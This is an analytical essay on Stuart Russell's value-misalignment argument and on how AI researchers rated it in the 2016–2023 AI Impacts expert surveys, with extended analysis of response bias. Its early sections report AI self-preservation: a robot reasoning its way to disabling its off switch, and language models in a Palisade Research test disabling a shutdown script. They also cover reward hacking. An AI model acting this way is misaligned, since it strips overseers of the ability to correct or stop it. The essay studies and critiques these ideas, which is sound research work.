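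The survey team cut the part of Russell's comment that answers Lanier. In it, Russell pictured a machine connected to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure", which would not need drones. A decision maker with no means of acting is harmless, as Lanier says, but nobody can remove every means of acting from a system and still get much use out of it. A skilled agent can also do more damage than a clumsy one with the same equipment. Misuse by companies is an additional concern and doesn't show that Russell was wrong.

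One objection to the claim about values is that humanity has no single set of values for a machine to match. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responded to this objection by saying that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set. His answer is in tension with the excerpt, in which he wrote of "the values of the human race". Still, if the objection is right, a mismatch is more likely and a complete solution less likely, because any fixed utility function will conflict with what some people want.

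Even a single passenger's wishes are hard to list. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh recalls getting stuck behind self-driving cars in San Francisco. Programmers had designed the cars to avoid moving objects, so they would stop for something like a plastic bag in the wind. The example supports Russell's premise, though the harm was minor.

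The most disputed premise is that machines would try to preserve themselves. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that animals try to stay alive because evolution selected those that did, and that machines have no such history. Russell usually answers with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so maximizing the score favors disabling the switch even if the robot has no fear of death.

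This answers LeCun's point about evolution, but it doesn't establish the premise as Russell worded it. The robot must know about the switch, be able to disable it, and have nothing in its objective that penalizes tampering by 0.1 or more. Russell wrote that "any" sufficiently capable system would seek to survive, yet his later research aims to design exceptions. A machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because it can learn from their wish to do so. The premise is much stronger if it covers only machines with fixed goals.

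Some critics accept that a machine might resist but think that people would simply switch it off. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell compares switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. The comparison works if the machine is far more capable than its operators and already working against them, but it does not help show that the machine would work against them.

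In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before the end. Some models disabled the script and carried on. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly the models were told to allow the shutdown. A model can therefore resist shutdown without an evolved survival instinct. The results fit Russell's explanation, in which survival is a means to finishing a task, but they also fit a simpler one, in which training had rewarded models for getting past obstacles.

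A more practical objection to the claim about extreme values is that engineers have seen many cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective, and have usually just fixed the objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that most known examples are harmless. Those they cite come from papers published between 2015 and 2019, when systems were much weaker.

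They reply with a proof that a good record with weak systems may be misleading. In their model, a designer gives an agent some information about the designer's wishes, and the agent chooses whatever best serves a fixed objective based on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than the result an agent would achieve if it knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and an agent of limited capability can be useful.

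The proof covers objectives learned from human feedback as well as those written by hand. But it assumes that nobody changes the objective later, so readers who expect developers to keep correcting their systems can accept the proof and remain unworried. It also does not cover training a system to imitate human actions. Marklund and colleagues reply that people want very advanced AI to do things they cannot do themselves, such as curing cancer, and that imitation won't achieve these.

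### The three questions

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the full wording. Everyone who received this part of the survey saw the excerpt and then three questions. In short form, they were:

| Subject | Question | Five answers, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Does the argument point "at an important problem"? | Two begin with "No": "not a real problem" and "not an important problem". Three begin with "Yes": "a moderately important problem", "a very important problem" and "among the most important problems in the field" |
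| Value | How valuable is work on it "today", next to work on other AI problems? | From "much less valuable" to "much more valuable", with "as valuable as other problems" in the middle |
| Hardness | How hard is it, next to other AI problems? | From "much easier" to "much harder", with "as hard as other problems" in the middle |

Grace and colleagues' 2018 paper printed the fourth answer option on importance as "an important problem", omitting "very". Readers who know only the paper will therefore think respondents chose a weaker statement than they did.

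The importance scale leans towards agreement. Three of its five options are versions of "yes", so someone who ticked a box at random would say "yes" 60% of the time. An undecided person might choose the middle option, which is "Yes, a moderately important problem". The other two scales are balanced around a neutral answer, and respondents must compare the problem with others in AI. On the importance scale, a generous respondent could call every problem in the field very important. Both differences make the question about value a harder test of support.

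That question is awkward for people who have just answered "not a real problem", because they must still say how valuable and how hard the problem is. They might call a problem that doesn't exist "much easier" than the rest, or "much harder" because nobody can solve it.

The questionnaire also attributes the excerpt to Russell, whose name most AI researchers would recognise from his textbook. Naming a quoted source is good practice, but some respondents may have been reluctant to say that a leading figure's problem wasn't real. The survey teams introduced the argument for an intelligence explosion with "Some people have argued the following", without naming anyone, and they could have done the same with Russell's. Since every respondent saw his name, the answers can't show how much difference it made.

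Respondents also saw no counter-argument. Those new to the subject had to think up objections like Lanier's or LeCun's themselves, during a survey that the organisers expected to take 12 minutes in 2016 and 15 in 2022. Other parts of the questionnaire were biased towards scepticism about AI risk. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about AI risk are "due to misunderstandings of AI research", with answers from "almost entirely" to "hardly at all", so nobody could answer "not at all". But the teams gave each respondent only some of the questions, so the two biases did not necessarily cancel out for any one person.

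Neither questionnaire has a "don't know" option for the three questions, so a respondent with no opinion had to pick an answer or leave the question blank. A tick in the middle of the importance scale counted as a "yes". In 2022 AI Impacts offered "Don't want to say" only when asking where respondents had been undergraduates. Both surveys opened with a request for "current best guesses", which is sensible for forecasts, where everyone is uncertain, but works less well for an argument that a person may be reading for the first time.

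Respondents also could not choose an answer saying that the problem was important but the argument wrong. A researcher with that view would naturally have picked one of the three answers that began with "yes". They could explain their disagreement only in an optional comment box, and the percentages do not include comments.

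## How the answers changed between 2016 and 2022

The median rating of Russell's problem rose from moderately important in 2016 to very important in 2022. Over the same period, the median rating of work on the problem rose from less valuable than work on other problems in AI to equally valuable. The rise is too large to be due to chance, and most of it persisted in 2023. Its cause is harder to determine because the surveys mostly reached different people each time.

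### How many people answered

Both surveys went to NeurIPS and ICML authors, but in 2022 AI Impacts invited only a random half of the 2021 authors and left the other half to another team's survey. That shouldn't affect the comparison, since a random half of a large group holds much the same opinions as the whole.

AI Impacts' printout of the 2016 questionnaire has seven steps, some with alternative sets of questions. The excerpt from Russell and its three questions are labelled "6 of 7", and so is a separate question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, so each respondent probably saw only one or the other. Figures from the 2023 survey fit this reading. That year, 1,322 people answered the question about importance and 1,329 answered the question about priority, a total of 2,651, and 2,650 people finished the survey.

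The results tables for 2016 and 2022 give percentages for Russell's three questions but not how many people answered them. Grace and colleagues do report that 167 people answered the priority question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If the software divided respondents about evenly in those years too, roughly as many people answered the questions on Russell's argument. In 2022, 536 people finished the survey, which would leave 273 for Russell's questions. These are estimates, and the public datasets could be used to get an actual count.

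### The three questions

The 2016 and 2022 percentages come from the pages already mentioned and from Grace and colleagues' 2018 paper. The 2023 percentages come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some columns add up to slightly more or less than 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
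| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Value of work today | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
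| Hardness | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

Respondents chose from the same answers each time. The 2018 paper's table omits the word "very", which appears in the 2016 questionnaire and on AI Impacts' page of 2016 results.

The printout numbers the last two answers 5 and 4, in the wrong order, so an analyst working from the numbers could have swapped their percentages. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that 34% chose the top answer in 2016 and only 5% chose the one below it. Either way, the two answers total 39%.

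Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who thought value misalignment was a very important problem, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39% to 58%. The share who thought it at least moderately important rose from 70% to 82%. The share who thought work on it was at least as valuable as work on other AI problems rose from 36% to 60%, and the share who thought it was harder than other AI problems rose from 33% to 57%.

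On all three questions, a larger share of answers fell in the upper part of the five-point scale in 2022 than in 2016, wherever one divides the scale.

The share of respondents who called the problem "among the most important problems in the field" rose from 5% in 2016 to 21% in 2022. This accounts for 16 of the 19 points gained by the top two answers on importance. The share who thought the problem wasn't real fell from 11% to 4%.

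The questions about value and hardness compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI, so the answers could change without anyone thinking differently about Russell's problem. Between 2016 and 2022 machines became much better at translating text, transcribing speech and recognising images. A researcher who regarded those problems as nearly solved would naturally rank the remaining problems as harder. Only the top answer on the importance scale involves a comparison, so that scale is better evidence that opinions of the problem itself changed.

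### Could the rise be luck?

Two random samples will give somewhat different answers even if opinion in the field stays the same. Statisticians usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if luck alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. For two shares p₁ and p₂, with n answers behind each, this requires approximately

n ≥ 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

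For the top two answers on importance, p₁ is 0.39 and p₂ is 0.58, so n must be at least

3.84 × (0.238 + 0.244) ÷ 0.036 ≈ 51.

The rise is statistically significant if at least about 52 people answered in each year, and probably three to five times that many did. The table gives the corresponding minimum for the other changes. Its last column shows the range in which the true rise probably lies (a 95% confidence interval), assuming that 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

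| Share of respondents who called the problem | 2016 | 2022 | Rise in points | Answers needed each year | Likely range of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 12 | 96 | 4 to 20 |
| Very important or higher | 39% | 58% | 19 | 52 | 9 to 29 |
| Among the most important | 5% | 21% | 16 | 33 | 10 to 22 |
| At least as valuable to work on as others | 36% | 60% | 24 | 32 | 15 to 33 |
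| Harder or much harder than others | 33% | 57% | 24 | 32 | 15 to 33 |

The rise from 70% to 82% is the weakest result, but even it is significant if the estimated numbers of respondents are roughly right. All the other results would be significant with a third as many respondents. The ranges are wide, though, so where the surveys show a 19-point rise in agreement, the real change among these authors could be half that or half as much again.

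A few people took the survey in both years, so the samples aren't completely independent. This probably makes the test slightly too conservative, because people tend to give similar answers both times. More seriously, the test accounts for chance in who received which questions and who replied, but not for the possibility that worried researchers were more eager to take part in 2022 than in 2016.

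### The 2023 check

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023, 41% of respondents called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field. The total of 54% is 15 points above the 2016 figure and four points below the 2022 figure, a drop that could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts had added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, but this seems to have made little difference. Grace and colleagues report that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

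The total stayed stable, but the share of people choosing the top answer fell from 21% in the 2022 survey to 13% in the survey 14 months later. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a drop this large only about three times in a thousand. Either some researchers came to see the problem as less important in that time, or the 2022 sample included unusually many people who rated it highly. The 13% figure is the better estimate of how many researchers rank Russell's problem among the field's most important, because it is more recent and comes from about five times as many people.

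Answers about the problem's difficulty barely changed, with 57% calling it harder than other problems in both years. The value question is the only one of the three on which respondents clearly moved further in the same direction as before. The share who thought the work at least as valuable as work on other problems rose again, from 60% to 70%, also a larger change than chance would normally produce.

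### Support for safety research

The other question at step six was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it did at the time. The questionnaire defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples ranged from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks.

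| Society should prioritise safety research | 2016 (167 answers) | 2022 (263 answers) | 2023 (1,329 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

Support for more research, counting the last two answers together, rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Sources differ by a point or two. For 2016, the 2018 paper gives 47% in its table and 48% in its text, and for 2022, Grace and colleagues' later paper gives 68%. Support rose between 2016 and 2022 on any of these figures. Given 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the true increase was probably between 11 and 29 points. The one-point rise in 2023 is not statistically significant.

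The share of respondents who answered "more" was roughly constant across the surveys. The share who answered "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the share who answered "about the same" fell by nearly as much. More people were working on AI safety in 2022 than in 2016, so respondents who wanted more research in 2022 were asking for an increase on a larger amount.

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added research on bias in AI models to the list of examples that half the respondents saw. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two halves' answers, so there was no clear sign that the addition persuaded people who care about discrimination but not about machines escaping human control.

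If each respondent saw either this question or Russell's argument, but not both, the two results come from different people. Both groups shifted by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, which makes chance an even less plausible explanation. The similar shifts don't make participation bias any less plausible, because both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

### Answers that stayed the same

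Respondents in 2022 were more alarmed than those in 2016 on some questions but gave similar answers on several related ones, which helps in deciding between explanations for the change.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who gave the intelligence-explosion argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
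| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of an extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Respondents found the argument for an intelligence explosion about as convincing in 2022 as in 2016. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome also stayed the same, but the median for an extremely good outcome halved. So respondents seem to have become less hopeful about advanced AI and more inclined to see Russell's problem as important, though the typical respondent doesn't seem to have become more afraid of catastrophe.

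*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, midway between the other two. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2018, and 524 took part. The median respondent gave a 20% probability to an extremely good outcome, the same as in 2016, and 2% to an extremely bad one.

The 2019 outcome figures are a poor guide to when opinion on Russell's problem began to shift. At face value, they show that researchers had become no more worried by 2019 and perhaps a little less. But the questions weren't the same, and a difference between 2% and 5% can easily arise when respondents have no firm basis for choosing either number.

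### New people or changed minds

The field grew so fast that the people invited in 2016 can't have produced most of the rise, although some researchers surely changed their minds.

The 2016 team invited 1,634 authors. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 in 2022, and those were a random half, so the whole group had grown to roughly 8,500. Suppose that every one of the original 1,634 was still publishing at the two conferences in 2021, which is very generous. They would still have made up only 19% of the authors. Now suppose that all of them had come to see the problem as very important or more, while the newcomers answered exactly as people had in 2016. The total would have been

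19% × 100% + 81% × 39% ≈ 51%,

which is still seven points short of the actual 58%. On a more realistic assumption, in which the old authors' share rose from 39% to 58% like everyone else's, they would have contributed less than four of the 19 points.

Newcomers could account for the whole change. If 62% of them thought the problem at least very important, the total would reach 58% without anyone in the original group changing their mind.

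This calculation assumes that old and new authors were equally likely to reply, and that the organisers found email addresses for similar proportions of each group. It also counts anyone who wasn't on the 2016 list as a newcomer. A professor who had worked on AI since the 1990s but had no paper at NIPS or ICML in 2015 would count as new in 2022, and could well have changed her mind between the two surveys. But many of the newcomers must have been new to AI research. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, and the median respondent in 2023 had been in their research area for five, so a typical respondent in 2023 had started about two years after the first survey.

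There is a little evidence that newer researchers worry more. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with at least ten years in their field and 48% of those with at least twenty. The gap is small and the question was different, but the direction is what one would expect if people who entered the field after 2016 were more concerned than those already in it.

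AI Impacts designed a study that could separate the two explanations. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them questions they had answered before, instead of questions chosen at random again. Comparing each person's two sets of answers would show how many had changed their minds. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey describes this matched panel but gives no results from it. Perhaps 170 people answered the questions about Russell's argument in 2016, so if a fifth of them replied again, there would be only about 35 pairs of answers to compare.

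Turnover is the best-supported explanation so far for most of the rise. The calculation doesn't show why the new authors thought differently. They may have heard about the problem as students, unlike their older colleagues, or people who already cared about it may have been more likely to go into AI.

### Better AI systems

AI systems improved greatly between the two surveys, which may have led researchers to take the dangers more seriously. Large language models and image generators were already well known among researchers by the time of the 2022 survey. ChatGPT can't have affected the answers, because the survey closed in August and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

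The forecasts don't support the version of this explanation in which better systems made advanced AI seem closer. In 2022 respondents put the even-odds date for HLMI only one year earlier than respondents had in 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, of 18 narrower tasks comparable with 2016, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, researchers' expected date became later for 15 and earlier for three. The share of respondents who thought progress in their area had sped up during their careers fell from 67% to 56%.

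The following year provides a better test of whether people consider Russell's problem more important when HLMI seems closer. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the problem's importance rating stayed about the same. The share of people who thought work on the problem was at least as valuable as other work did rise. This makes sense because the question was about the value of working on it "today", and a closer deadline makes a problem more urgent without making it more important.

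The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but six years had passed, so HLMI was about 38 years away instead of 45. This may explain part of the change in answers about value, though seven years probably made little difference to respondents whose forecasts differed by decades.

Another possible explanation is that better systems let researchers see the problem for themselves. Anyone who had worked with a large language model by 2022 had probably watched it produce fluent text that was false or offensive, because its training rewarded likely text rather than true or decent text. That is a mild case of getting what one asks for instead of what one wants. Seeing it happen would make Russell's argument more believable without moving anyone's forecast earlier, and would also explain why many more people rated the problem as hard.

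This second version fits all the figures, but none of the survey answers test it directly. The 2016 questionnaire included an optional box where respondents could explain their answers about Russell's argument, but the software showed it to only about one in ten of them, perhaps 17 people. That is too few for a useful comparison with later years.

### The influence of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book is another possible cause, but these surveys can't show what effect it had. It came out two years before the first survey, so none of them measured opinion on Russell's argument before the book. The 2016 questionnaire included a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but none about what they had read, so there are no separate 2016 figures for readers and non-readers to compare with later ones.

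The timing isn't especially strong evidence that the book changed researchers' answers. Russell published his own popular account of the problem, *Human Compatible*, in 2019, between the two surveys, and by then university courses and conference workshops also covered the subject. A researcher who joined the field in 2018 could have met the argument in any of these places.

### Different volunteers

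The remaining possibility is that a different mix of people replied, so the answers changed more than opinion did. About one in five of those invited replied in 2016 and about one in six in 2022, so the mix could easily have changed.

Some of the 2022 figures suggest that very worried researchers were somewhat overrepresented in that year's sample. The mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome rose from 9% to 14% in 2022, then returned to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The share choosing the top answer on Russell's problem rose to 21% in 2022, then fell to 13% in 2023.

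But other figures are evidence against a large influx. AI Impacts put two questions about human extinction to small groups in 2022 and to larger ones in 2023, and the mean answers were almost the same in both years (16% both times on one question, and 21% in 2022 and 19% in 2023 on the other). If the 2022 sample had been much more worried, those answers should have been higher as well. The 2022 respondents were also not generally sympathetic to people who worry about AI. 59% of those asked said that concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

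Suppose that 39% of researchers thought the problem at least very important in both 2016 and 2022, and that the 2016 sample was accurate. For bias to raise that share to 58% among the 2022 respondents, researchers who held this view must have been more than twice as likely to reply as those who didn't, with response rates of about 25% and 12%. To produce the 54% found in 2023, they would still have had to be nearly twice as likely to reply.

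A gap that size is possible, since a survey about the future of AI is more interesting to people who think about the subject. But the gap would have had to appear after 2016 and then last through a change of venues and an offer of $50 to every participant. A smaller gap in 2022 alone is much more plausible. It could explain the brief peak in the top answer, and most of the 15-point rise between 2016 and 2023 would still be a real difference in opinion.

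## Who answered and who did not

Nearly four in five of the researchers invited in 2016 did not reply, and the proportion was higher in 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents thought of Russell's argument, but there is some evidence about who they were. We can also calculate how far their opinions would have to differ from the respondents' to overturn the main findings.

### How many replied

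| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replied | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Reached the end | not published | 536 (13%) | 2,650 (14%) |

The 2023 response rate depends on who counts as invited. The organisers collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459, and Grace and colleagues calculate their 15% from that total. The rate would be 13% if every name on the list were counted. For 2022, AI Impacts gives only the number of people it contacted. If 8% of those addresses failed, as in 2023, the response rate among working addresses was about 19%.

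The row for people who reached the end matters more for Russell's argument, which came at step six of seven in 2016. In 2022, 27% of respondents left early, compared with 5% in 2023, and only about one in eight of the people invited in 2022 reached the end. Most of those who left early in 2022 seem to have stopped well before step six. Grace and colleagues count just 559 answers that year to the question about good and bad outcomes, which came at step three in 2016. That question was the first to mention human extinction, and some people may have stopped because they disliked it. Others may have been tired by the forecasts before it.

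### How the organisers recruited people

For each survey, the organisers emailed authors individually instead of circulating a link anyone could use. In 2022 they got the addresses from the conference papers, other public data and the records of the two earlier surveys.

The organizers deliberately kept the invitations vague to avoid putting off people who find talk of AI's dangers silly. The 2016 email did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the opening screen, which AI Impacts has published, describes the survey only as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". The 2023 invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress.

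Respondents in 2016 received a financial reward. For the 2023 survey, the team first tested whether payment affected the response rate. On 11 October it offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one pilot group of about 1,000 addresses and nothing to another of about the same size. The paid group replied at a "substantially higher" rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. It sent the main invitations on 15 October, so it based this decision on at most four days of replies.

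Grace and colleagues do not give separate response rates for the paid and unpaid groups, so readers can't tell how much the money helped. They also report no comparison of the two groups' opinions, which would have helped test whether interest in the topic was drawing worried people into the survey. If it was, the unpaid group should have been more worried than the paid one.

Reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led the series since 2016, responded to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that the 2022 invitations had response rates of 8–9% before several reminders raised the total to about 17%. In 2023 most people received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks.

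People who reply only after several reminders probably resemble non-respondents more than people who reply at once do. Comparing early and late answers would be an easy way to test for participation bias, but the team hasn't published such a comparison.

### Respondents and non-respondents in 2016

After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up respondents and a random sample of non-respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The table's last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between the two groups at least as large as the one observed.

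| | Respondents (406) | Non-respondents (399) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, mean | 2,741 | 4,528 | 1% |
| Years since starting a PhD, mean | 8.6 | 11.1 | under 0.1% |
| Men | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Women | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% | 28% |
| First degree in North America | 25% | 22% | 31% |

Respondents were less cited, less senior and more often men than non-respondents. All three differences are statistically significant, but Grace and colleagues call them small. The citation gap is not small, however, since non-respondents had 65% more citations on average. A few famous people don't account for the whole gap, because it remains when the averages are taken on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large values. Those averages correspond to about 365 citations for a respondent and 600 for a non-respondent.

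Such differences bias the results only if opinion varies with them. In 2016 neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but Grace and colleagues did not publish a similar breakdown of answers about Russell's argument. Gender can't have mattered much, because even if every man had called the problem important and every woman had dismissed it, weighting women correctly would have moved the result by less than five points. Seniority might matter slightly, because researchers who had been in the field longer were a little less worried about extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey.

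The table covers 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 who officially took part, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger number probably includes people who opened the survey but answered nothing. The researchers took the demographic details from public sources, so they could have included such people. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (15%) left without answering a question. The 54 extra people in 2016 are a similar proportion, 13% of 406.

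The later paper offers some support for this explanation. It lists 259 responses in 2016 to the question about the date of HLMI and 97 to the alternative question about the automation of all jobs. Each person should have received one of the two questions at the first step, and the total of 356 is much closer to 352 than to 406. If the explanation is right, the table slightly understates the differences between people who answered and people who did not, because it counts some people who did not answer among those who did.

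### The 2023 checks

The team repeated the exercise in 2023 with 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Grace and colleagues report in an appendix to their 2025 paper that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that most groups responded at similar rates.

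The team then checked whether these characteristics were associated with different opinions about when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. Most were not. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. People with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median probability of human extinction or something similar was 10%, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans. People in Asia replied less often, so correcting for that would show slightly more worry among researchers.

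Skipped questions are a minor problem. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question on when machines could replace AI researchers.

None of these checks concerns Russell's argument directly. The team has also not published a comparison of respondents with non-respondents for 2022, the year when the largest share of respondents called his problem at least very important.

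### What the silent majority could change

The widest possible effect of non-response is easy to calculate. Let r be the response rate, a the share of respondents who agree with a statement and x the unknown share of non-respondents who would agree. The share among everyone invited is then

r × a + (1 − r) × x.

In 2016, the response rate was 21%, and 70% of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important. The share of everyone invited who held that view was therefore between about 15% (21% × 70%), if no non-respondents agreed, and 94%, if all of them did. The table gives the corresponding ranges for the other years and for the stronger answers. Its last column shows how many non-respondents would have to agree for a majority of everyone invited to agree.

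| Russell's problem is | Year | Respondents who agreed | Possible share of all invited | Non-respondents needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 2016 | 70% | 15–94% | 45% |
| | 2022 | 82% | 14–97% | 43% |
| | 2023 | 86% | 13–98% | 44% |
| Very important or higher | 2016 | 39% | 8–87% | 53% |
| | 2022 | 58% | 10–93% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 54% | 8–93% | 49% |

(Counting the people who left the 2022 survey early as non-respondents widens that year's first range to 10–98%.)

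The ranges are too wide to show even that agreement rose. A larger survey would not narrow them, because their width depends only on the share of people who didn't reply. That is why the 2023 ranges are the widest, although that survey had by far the most respondents.

The last column is more useful than the extreme cases because readers can judge how plausible it is. In 2022, 82% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. That would be a minority view among everyone invited only if fewer than 43% of non-respondents shared it, at least 39 points below the share among respondents. People who held this view would then have been more than four and a half times as likely to reply as people who did not. In 2016, a ratio of 2.3 would have been enough.

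The finding that a majority thought the problem very important is much more fragile. In 2022, it would fail if non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely to agree than respondents. That would happen if researchers who agreed were only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as those who didn't. The differences in response rates that the team measured by industry, gender and citations in 2023 were all at least that large. Opinion may not affect replies as strongly as a person's job does, but an effect of that size would not be surprising.

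### The critics' case

Critics suspect that people who already cared about AI risk were more likely to answer the survey than those who think the risk is overblown. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined. Like Dreyfus a decade earlier, he objected to the questionnaire itself. He thought many questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that HLMI would exist.

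Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". The citation figures from both years suggest she was right about junior people. She also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, a problem that a higher response rate would not have fixed.

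The sponsors could also have affected who replied. The 2023 invitation gave the organisers' names and affiliations, including AI Impacts, and linked to the earlier surveys. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Anyone who recognised the name could guess what the survey would ask, even if the email was vague. Researchers who sympathised with the movement may therefore have been more likely to take part than those who thought it distracted attention from present harms.

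These effects would all bias the results in the same direction, and with a response rate of 15–21%, they could be large. The demographic checks can't rule them out, because LinkedIn pages don't show what people think about AI risk.

### Grace's replies

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and some have written to her to make sure their colleagues received an invitation. She argues that there are too few of them to matter. In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this figure as a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of respondents.

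She also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a question are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so this is her best evidence that the 5% figure was not due to enthusiasts being more likely to respond. It doesn't rule out that sceptics with firm views stayed away. She has not published the same breakdown for Russell's argument, though anyone could attempt it with the public data.

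According to a table in the appendix to the 2025 paper, 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If so, a survey that attracted interested people would get much more pessimistic answers. But the 71% is probably a mistake. In the next table, both groups have a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The first table also fits badly with the overall results, because its two groups would account for nearly all the respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, leaving almost none among the many who had thought "a moderate amount" about the subject.

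Grace reports that in 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of sponsor logos, including those of Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. Response rates were similar for all the combinations, but she says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Similar response rates would also be compatible with bias, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptical ones. Comparing respondents' answers across the combinations would be a better test for bias.

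She thinks she would be unlikely to bend the results to please funders, because money for such surveys has been easy to find and much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but researchers who distrusted the funders may still have chosen not to respond.

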